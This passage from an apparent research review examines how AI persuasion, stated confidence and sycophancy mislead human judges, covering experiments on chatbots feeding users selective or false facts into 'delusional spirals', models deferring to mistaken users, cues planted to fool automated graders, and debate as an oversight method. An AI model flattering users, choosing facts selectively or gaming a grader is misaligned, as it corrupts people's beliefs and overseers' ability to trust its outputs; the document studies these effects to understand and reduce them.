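| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

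Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it supplies. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 conditions, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The evidence for this explanation is inconclusive. The percentages are based on only 13 averages, and the slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though it made more than twice as many claims as their four or five.

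A large number of claims could persuade for several reasons, and the data don't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a listener finds convincing. Listeners might also treat the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong. This is probably reasonable when the speaker is a person, since someone who can produce dozens of specific facts from memory usually knows the subject, but a model can produce them on any side of any issue.

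Listeners had little sense of which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with changes of opinion. In this setting, then, listeners gave a specific claim about the same weight whether or not it was true.

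Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's advantage in this experiment. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, although it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this result with *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), where the density of extreme intensifiers helped explain a model's advantage over paid human persuaders. A judge who learned to discount a forceful tone could still be persuaded by a model that calmly lists facts.

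The shifts in opinion don't by themselves show that anybody made a mistake, because a policy stance has no correct answer. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The participants were online volunteers, and all the persuaders were strangers to them. People may respond differently to somebody they already trust.

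### A persuader that knows more

An AI system may persuade people because it has better arguments. A model is trained on more text than any debater has read, and someone who changes her mind after hearing sixteen accurate facts she didn't know may be responding correctly to evidence. On this view, the AI is like the student who saw the better picture of the culprit and usually won the argument, and rightly so. In the 2025 study, 81% of all the models' claims were rated accurate. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the fair comparison is with the persuasion people would otherwise encounter, much of which is selective or misleading.

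This argument is strong when the model chooses its conclusion because of what it knows, but weaker in these experiments, where the researchers assigned the conclusion. If a model could argue equally well for the opposite stance, its success in persuading a listener gives her little reason to prefer either one. Such a model is like the partisan in the expert network, who affirms a claim whatever the facts are. Each fact it cites may still be good evidence, but the listener has to take into account that the facts were chosen to support one side.

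### What a model's prose tells a reader

People also overrate models that are asked only to explain an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which readers don't normally see. They calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers or to the statement that its answer was true.

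The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only 59% to 60% for ratings by readers of the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

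Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, perhaps partly because of the questions used. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right. People used to a more reliable chatbot might reasonably expect better. But this wouldn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

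A second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants trusted an answer more when the model wrote that it was sure, and less when it wrote that it wasn't. They also trusted longer explanations more, but these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so at a rate of 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Length was at least a weak sign of skill among human forecasters, but here it raised readers' confidence without giving them any useful information. These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

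*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used about twice as many three-part lists as the experts (7.1 per essay against 3.7) and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. They also used twice as much of what Bakhshi calls "performed hesitancy", phrases that sound uncertain without tying the doubt to any evidence. About 24% of the models' essays ended by leaving the question open, compared with 3% of the experts' essays and 8% of the non-experts'.

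If this holds up, a reader can't correct for model prose just by discounting bold wording, because the prose also contains too many signs of caution. Among human forecasters, signs of careful thought were better cues than a confident tone, but a model can add those signs to any essay.

The evidence has serious limits. A language model labelled the texts, and Bakhshi didn't fully check its labels against human ones. The prompt told the models to take a clear position, answer a counterargument and be honest about uncertainty, which may have produced some of the hesitant phrases. Most importantly, the study didn't check whether the essays' claims were true, so it shows that models write differently from people but not that their tone is less closely tied to accuracy.

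### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

A reader can also ask a model to rate its confidence as a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones.

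The LifeEval question set varies in difficulty while keeping the same kind of question. A model is told a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. On average, the models reported 34% confidence for the one-year margin, when the real probability was about 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%.

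The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had very different results from the other six, and averages across all 11 models don't show this.

| LifeEval results | Average stated confidence | Average real probability of being right | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.94 |
| Other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.48 |

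The reasoning models' confidence was therefore highly informative on this test. It may be less informative elsewhere, since LifeEval is a single, unusual task and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The newest models tested came out in 2025, so these results may not describe current ones. The researchers also asked for explicit numbers and didn't ask the models to persuade anybody. As with the forecasters, a model can give a good probability even if the tone of the surrounding text is uninformative.

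Training for calibration can keep a model's stated probabilities informative because it penalises exaggeration. A developer can train the model on questions with known answers and check every response, which a listener can't do. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives a probability of 60% receives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If it gives 95%, the average penalty rises to 0.36. The model minimises its penalty by reporting its true chance of being right, whereas a model rewarded for changing people's minds has no such incentive.

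Michael and colleagues warn that if users prefer confident answers, ordinary training on their preferences may teach a model to report more confidence than it should.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what readers would gain if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. From their second experiment, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose tone matched the model's confidence in the answer, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. With these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Readers' own answers were no more accurate, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted.

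An AI system optimised to persuade can also write "I am 80% sure", and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which kind of training produced it. She needs a test of how well that system's stated confidence matches its accuracy on questions with known answers, preferably on the same kind of task.

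## Whether a reader who knows the speaker's aims can still be misled

A reader who knows how an optimised speaker chooses what to say can correct for this when she forms her beliefs. For example, if she knows that a system sends the most confident of ten drafts, she gives its confident tone a likelihood ratio of 1.01 instead of 2, and the tone no longer misleads her. But the speaker can still steer her decisions, and most readers don't know how the speaker chooses.

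### What Bayes' rule guarantees

A reader has a correct model of a speaker if she knows, for each message, how often the speaker would send it if the claim were true and how often if it were false. Such a reader is calibrated, so 80% of the claims she ends up 80% sure of are true. Her belief also stays the same on average. In the first section's example, a judge who starts at 50% hears a confident tone 60% of the time, which raises her belief to 67%, and a hedged tone 40% of the time, which lowers it to 25%. The average is still 50%. A speaker can't raise this average, because if hearing a message would raise her belief, not hearing it is a reason to lower her belief.

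Calibration also limits how often she can be badly wrong. Suppose she considers 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims, and accepts a claim and stops listening to the argument for it once she is 99% sure it is true. At least 99% of the claims she accepts must be true. Since only 1,000 are true, she can accept at most about 10 of the false ones, or 1%, however long the speaker talks.

### The prosecutor and the judge

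These guarantees limit the speaker less than they seem to. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. She considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows all of this.

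If the prosecutor reports nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for 60 of every 100 defendants, including all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 has a one-half probability of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

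The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 are.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 70 |

The judge holds no false belief about how likely any defendant is to be guilty. Her average belief is still 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%). Yet she convicts 30 innocent people, and her verdicts are no better than if she had heard nothing.

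The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision is all or nothing. When his report lowers her belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to zero, he loses nothing, because she would have acquitted anyway. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to her belief, the average fine would be 30% of the maximum whatever investigation he chose. A stricter standard would also limit him, since he could get only 33 convictions per 100 defendants if she required 90% certainty.

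The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes. If she thinks only 25% of defendants are guilty, the same report raises her estimate to just 44%, and she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior. AI developers have conversation data, so they can estimate such beliefs better than most human persuaders can.

The requirement to report honestly can also benefit the prosecutor himself. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies speakers who can sometimes replace the official report with a message of their choice. Suppose the prosecutor can do this with some known probability, and always reports guilt when he can. If that probability is at most 3/7, he can still get 60 convictions by making the investigation more accurate. Above 3/7, too many innocent defendants receive a guilty report, and the judge stops convicting anyone. A speaker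 who can't bind himself to honest reporting may therefore be less able to persuade a well-informed judge.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

A chatbot makes no such commitment, and its users usually have only a vague idea of how it selects facts. To explain why some people become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with her (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026).

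In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. She starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with probability 70% and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
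3. The bot reports one fact. With a probability that the researchers call π, it gives a sycophantic reply, which is whatever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. A *naive* user assumes the bot always picks at random, so each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once the reports supporting it outnumber the others by 12, since 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1.

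With an impartial bot (π = 0), spirals were very rare. The rules imply a rate below 0.8%, within the 1% limit. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all conversations spiraled. A bot that invented random claims, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but significantly fewer.

The table shows why agreement is more harmful than random error. It gives the probability that a report supports the truth.

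| What the user has just said | Impartial report | Sycophantic report, invention allowed | Sycophantic report, true facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | 60% | 100% | 84% |
| Vaccines are dangerous | 60% | 0% | 36% |

Suppose the bot may invent facts and π is 0.5. Once the user is less than 40% sure of the truth, the bot's reports support the falsehood more often than not. She then states the falsehood more often, which leads the bot to support it more often. Two early reports supporting the falsehood are enough to lower her confidence in the truth from 50% to 31%. About three in ten naive users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood.

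### Selective truth

Chandra and colleagues tested whether preventing a bot from inventing facts would stop the spirals. Their bot could report only true facts but, when sycophantic, picked the one that best supported the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than a bot that could invent facts, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1.

The last column of the table shows how this works. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can find a true fact that supports her 64% of the time, because it has two to choose from. An impartial bot would report one only 40% of the time. With this bot, reports can favour the falsehood on average only if π is above about 0.42. Below that, they favour the truth on average at every level of belief, and spirals result from runs of bad luck that selection makes more common.

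The naive user is wrong about how the bot selects facts, and checking each fact would not reveal her mistake. A user who knew that the bot was always sycophantic but never lied would give an agreeing fact a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. She would give a disagreeing fact a higher ratio than usual, 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, because such a bot disagrees only when both of its facts contradict her.

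### The informed user

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows both of the bot's strategies but not how often it uses each. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and vaccines at the same time. Spirals were much rarer than for the naive user. When the bot could invent facts, the rate of spirals was still significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, but it fell from 0.6 upwards because such heavy flattery is easy to detect. When the bot could report only true facts, the rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful bot was more effective at causing spirals in this user, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to selective reporting being harder to detect than invention.

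They compare this result with the prosecutor's success against a judge who knows his strategy. The comparison is only partly apt, because their bot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular, and the informed user, unlike the judge, is uncertain how the speaker behaves. Because her model is otherwise correct, the 1% limit still applies to her on average over all the values of π that she considers possible, but not to each value separately. She can be wrong more often with a moderately sycophantic bot, which she trusts too much, and less often with an extreme one, which she soon stops trusting.

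The paper's alarming title therefore applies most to the naive user, who updates perfectly but on a false assumption. The effect on the informed user is small, although even small rates matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Real users may also do worse than the simulated one. Chandra and colleagues describe two people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

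### How much depends on the assumptions

The result doesn't seem to depend on the simulation having only two hypotheses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, reaches a similar conclusion for any number of hypotheses. In their model, described in the first section, the chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hunch. Users' average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, because the hunches are drawn from their existing beliefs and the examples are drawn from the hunches. But each user grows surer of her own hunch.

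People can therefore be misled even when their average belief doesn't change. The prosecutor also leaves the judge's average belief unchanged, but half of the defendants the judge thinks are 50% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. The users in Batista and Griffiths's model, by contrast, become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Knowing the likelihoods is a stronger assumption. The simulated user knows exactly how strong the evidence from each headline is and treats 100 headlines as independent. If she gave each headline a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, reports for the falsehood would have to outnumber the others by 49, instead of 12, before she was 99% sure of it. Few conversations of 100 rounds would reach that margin by chance. Treating repeated or related reports as independent would instead make false certainty more likely.

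The most important assumption is probably that the user learns nothing outside the conversation. If she also reads impartial facts, each as informative as one of the bot's, the evidence can favour the truth on average, whatever she currently believes. Two outside facts per reply are enough if the bot always flatters but reports only true facts. She needs about five if it may also invent facts.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. They use equations from physics to describe how a chatbot pushes a belief towards one extreme or the other. The strength of the push is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. When the push exceeds a threshold, a belief in the middle becomes unstable and settles at an extreme. Strong and authentic outside evidence can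 bring it back, but this is harder if the bot selects the evidence to fit the user's belief.

Ghosh and colleagues disagree with Chandra and colleagues about whether an informed user can still be misled. Ghosh and colleagues assume she has almost no liking for flattery, which removes the feedback, so her escape follows from that assumption. Chandra and colleagues instead have her infer what the bot is doing, and she sometimes gets it wrong. Ghosh and colleagues do suggest a useful test for her. While undecided, she can start several separate conversations, lean slightly one way or the other in each, and see whether the bot argues for opposite conclusions.

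Users might not look for outside evidence that challenges their beliefs. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that even someone who chooses evidence to minimise her expected errors may prefer evidence that fits what she already believes. Her own reading might then correct her more slowly than the impartial facts in the calculation above would.

### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with 557 online participants, who tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that they increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

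| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Every sequence fitted the rule, so the chatbot misled people only by which ones it chose. Without instructions, it did about as much harm as when Batista and Griffiths told it to confirm guesses. The researchers didn't ask participants how they thought the chatbot chose its sequences, so the experiment doesn't show that participants were misled because they had a wrong model of the speaker. The task was also abstract, with little at stake. In the random condition, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

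Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite of what one might expect from these models. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with others and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

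The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than deciding alone did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

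The results may differ from the simulation's because the simulated bot reports one fact at a time, so a supporting fact takes the place of an opposing one. The real chatbot gave arguments on both sides, though in unequal numbers, and people had probably already thought of some of the arguments on their own side. The consultations were also brief and about unfamiliar problems, so they are weak evidence of what happens when someone discusses one belief with a chatbot for weeks.

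Records of such conversations exist, but only for a selected group. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chat logs in which 15% of user messages and 29% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion. A model with influence in both directions fitted better than one without influence from chatbot to user, which is consistent with a feedback loop. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when users raised it. Neither finding shows how often ordinary users spiral. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that most accounts of sycophancy, including simulations, focus too narrowly on how chatbots confirm particular beliefs.

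### Correcting the reader's model or adding evidence

Telling the naive user how her chatbot selects facts would help her, because she has the wrong model of the speaker. The judge already knows the prosecutor's strategy, so hearing about it wouldn't help her, and she needs evidence that he doesn't control.

Suppose the judge can order her own test of each defendant, which is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the prosecutor's evidence. The prosecutor knows about the test and redesigns his investigation. With 600 defendants, his best plan produces a report that leaves 500 of them 20% likely to be guilty and 100 of them 80% likely. The judge convicts all 100, since even a test indicating innocence lowers their probability of guilt only to 50%. Of the 500, she convicts the 160 for whom her test indicates guilt, which raises their probability of guilt to 50%.

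She now convicts 260 of the 600, or 43% instead of 60%, and her verdicts are right 80% of the time instead of 70%. She would be right just as often if she ignored the prosecutor and used only her own test.

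## What is gained and lost by ignoring confidence and authority

The judge in the last example lost nothing by ignoring the prosecutor, because she had a good test of her own. Most judges have no such test, so they lose something by ignoring a speaker's confidence and standing. A judge can give these cues the weight they would deserve if every speaker were honest, or give them less weight because some speakers fake them. Or someone else can hide a cue from her, for example by removing the author's name.

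Discounting is the best policy for a judge who knows how often confidence and authority are faked and can consistently give them the right weight, because it allows any weight from full to none. Judges often lack that knowledge or control, so the other two policies are worth considering.

### How many planted claims a cue can survive

In the first section's example, a confident tone accompanies 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If a judge with an even prior accepts every confident claim, two thirds of the claims she accepts are true. If she couldn't hear the tone and had no other evidence, only half of the claims she accepted would be true.

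Now suppose that somebody plants false claims in a confident tone, and that these make up a share f of all the confident claims she receives. (In the section on imitation, f was a share of speakers.) The share of accepted claims that are true is then

(1 − f) × 2/3

She does worse than a coin flip once f exceeds 1/4. f reaches 1/4 with only 40 planted claims for every 120 confident ones that nobody planted.

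A more informative cue stays useful even when a larger share of its appearances are planted on false claims. For a cue with likelihood ratio L and an even prior, the cue stops being useful when that share reaches (L − 1) ÷ 2L.

| Likelihood ratio of the cue | Accepted claims that are true, without planting | Planted share at which accepting is no better than a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 17% |
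| 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 44% |
| No false claim has the cue | 100% | 50% |

The best textual cues among human forecasters had a ratio of about 1.5, so one planted text in six would make them useless.

A 50% threshold is also low. If wrongly accepting a claim is one and a half times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the judge should accept only claims at least 60% likely to be true. The confident tone then stops being enough to justify acceptance at f = 10%.

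All the planted claims sound confident, so a hedged claim is still only 25% likely to be true. A judge who no longer trusts confident claims should therefore keep rejecting hedged ones, but she can't tell which claims are hedged if somebody hides the tone from her.

The planted share also depends on how many judgments rely on the cue. Hardly anyone would plant confident notes to fool one councillor, but a model that grades millions of answers is worth fooling. If a developer trains another model on the grader's verdicts, the cue can be planted without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever the grader rewards. A cue that is safe for a person to use can therefore be unsafe for an automated grader.

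### Hiding the author's name

Scientific journals have to decide whether reviewers should know who wrote a paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's name affects reviews. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Both men also co-authored the study. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and others no name. Reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it because the paper wasn't online.

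The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name can't have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

Huber and colleagues call this status bias. They suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to everything else, and argue that journals should at least hide authors' and reviewers' identities from each other. The reviewers' answers to six more specific questions support this interpretation. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, including whether the manuscript was well organised and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Inoua's name lowered the rating for the figures and tables. Reviewers could judge the organisation, figures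 and tables directly, so the author's reputation should not have affected those ratings.

The overall recommendation is different because it depends partly on things a reviewer can't check. She rarely reruns the analysis, and an economist whose work others have examined for decades may well make fewer hidden mistakes. The names were also accurate, unlike the invented experts in most label-swap experiments, although each reviewer saw at most one of the two. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on rejection, so many of them may have been close to the borderline, where modest evidence is enough to change a recommendation.

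*The cases for and against double-blind reviews* describes a test of this second reading. Prominent researchers presumably became prominent by doing good work. If good work fully explained their success, journals would accept their papers just as often when reviewers couldn't see their names. But this test works only if reviewers can see everything that matters in the manuscript, because otherwise removing the name also removes evidence.

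A rough check on Huber's figures suggests that the reviewers overreacted, at least to Inoua's name. Few authors are famous, so a reviewer who sees no name should already assume that the author probably isn't. Learning that the author is little known should therefore change her view only slightly. Yet the rejection rate was 17 points higher with Inoua's name than with no name. If every author were either a Smith or an Inoua, about 40% of papers would have to come from Smiths for the anonymous rate of 48.2% to be the weighted average of the two named rates. The check is rough because many authors fall in between and because a recommendation isn't a probability.

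Some reasons for hiding names don't depend on whether reviewers overreact to them. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* traces the demand for anonymity to the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, the principle that scientists should judge claims by the same impersonal criteria whoever makes them. Merton also described how eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. If names help papers get published, an author's publication record partly reflects earlier reputation, which makes it a weaker sign of quality.

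Hiding names may help novices less than the table suggests. When the invitation itself named the author, 38.5% of the researchers who replied agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. Those who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's were milder than the reviewers in the table, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name.

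The experiment also used only one paper and an extremely famous author. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities. But in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and found that the author's country or university had little effect. A university's standing is probably weaker evidence of a paper's quality than the author's own record, so the scientists may have been right to give it little weight.

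### Discounting what users and experts assert

Developers who want a less sycophantic language model need it to stop adopting its users' mistakes but still accept a correction from a textbook. Shapira and colleagues found that the tendencies to adopt mistakes and to accept corrections rise and fall together.

Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model answered a question correctly, they asked it again with an added sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer much more often when the sentence cited a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it cited only the user's belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described its record as better. When the user and another source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the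 source's answer more often than the user's.

The models followed the user's mistake about equally often whether or not the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer. They could use this information, since they acted on it in a separate task where it affected their score. The similar rates count against the view that models agree with users to please them, although a habit learned from pleasing people might persist when no user will see the answer.

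Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had answered incorrectly, each with a sentence endorsing the right answer, so that half of the suggestions were helpful. The first two rows of the table show how often two of the models adopted the suggestion. The other rows are illustrative and assume that each model gets 70% of questions right unaided, that its errors are independent of the adviser's, and that it adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often.

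| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the user's suggestion | 21% | 78% |
| Adopts a credible source's suggestion | 27% | 98% |
| Accuracy when users, right 40% of the time, make suggestions | 64% | 47% |
| Accuracy when sources, right 90% of the time, make suggestions | 75% | 90% |

If half of the suggestions came from these users and half from these sources, Opus 5 would be right about 70% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 68%, so neither would do better than with no suggestions. A test of sycophancy alone would still rank Opus 5 far ahead. A model that always followed the sources and never the users would be right 80% of the time. Models therefore need to distinguish between the two, and testing only sycophancy or only openness to correction doesn't measure how well they do so.

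The usual remedies didn't improve this distinction. Shapira and colleagues gave the models standing instructions not to agree too readily with the user. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made the models less willing to follow credible sources as well as users. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 among the four models above and 0.90 among two smaller open-weight ones. Similarly, the instruction in the experiment by Brown and colleagues reduced the graders' helpful reversals as well as their harmful ones.

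To find out whether the two tendencies have a common basis inside a model, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to zero in the two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They looked for weights whose removal would make a model less likely to give in to a mistaken user, while protecting those it needed for ordinary questions. None of the examples they used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source.

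On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Most of their other abilities barely changed. But both models responded less to reliable sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake. Measured in log-odds, Llama's response to these sources fell more for correct suggestions (53%) than for wrong ones (40%), while Qwen's fell more for wrong suggestions (36%) than for correct ones (25%).

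Shapira and colleagues also chose 1,000 weights using only examples of updating on reliable sources. These included 39% of the sycophancy weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. For comparison, the overlap was 85% and 70% when they chose the sycophancy weights again from new examples, and about 1% for a control based on recalling facts. So sycophancy and updating on reliable sources depend on some of the same weights but not all, and a better method might weaken sycophancy while keeping the updating. Shapira and colleagues think this will probably require targeted training. The pruning results come only from the two small models, so the evidence of a common basis in the larger ones is behavioural.

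A model may discount authority more selectively if it reasons before it answers. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, told six models that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. When Qwen-2.5 had to answer immediately, it switched to the professor's answer on 84% of the questions it had originally got right and 91% of those it had got wrong. When it reasoned step by step, the figures fell to 21% and 41%, so reasoning reduced switching more on the questions it had originally got right.

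Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, gave up more of its right answers when it reasoned (25%) than when it didn't (16%). Some models also made calculation errors or gave one-sided arguments that supported the suggested answer, which makes deference harder to spot. The professor was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning also makes models resist good advice.

### Whether an opponent makes persuasiveness informative

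Another option is to change what the judge hears. When a speaker optimised to persuade argues alone, the persuasiveness of the argument is weak evidence that it is right. Adding an equally skilled speaker who argues for the opposite answer means each can expose the other's mistakes. Researchers have proposed using such debates to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Adding an opponent doesn't restore the value of every cue. Suppose one speaker argues for a true claim and another for a false one, and 80% of drafts for true claims sound confident, compared with 40% for false claims. A judge who sides with the more confident speaker, and tosses a coin if they sound alike, is right 70% of the time when each speaker writes one draft. If both speakers choose the most confident of ten drafts, nearly all arguments sound confident, and the judge is right 50.3% of the time.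 Debate can help only if true claims remain easier to defend when both speakers optimise their arguments, for instance because there is more evidence for them that the judge can verify.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) set up debates that met this condition. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. In the debates, two models that had the story argued for opposite answers. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that matched the text.

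| Share of questions judged correctly | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 drafts and choosing the one that another model judged most persuasive. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard a single advocate. Debaters gained more when defending the right answer, but single advocates gained more when defending the wrong one. Earlier training may have left single advocates poor at arguing for falsehoods, giving them more room to improve.

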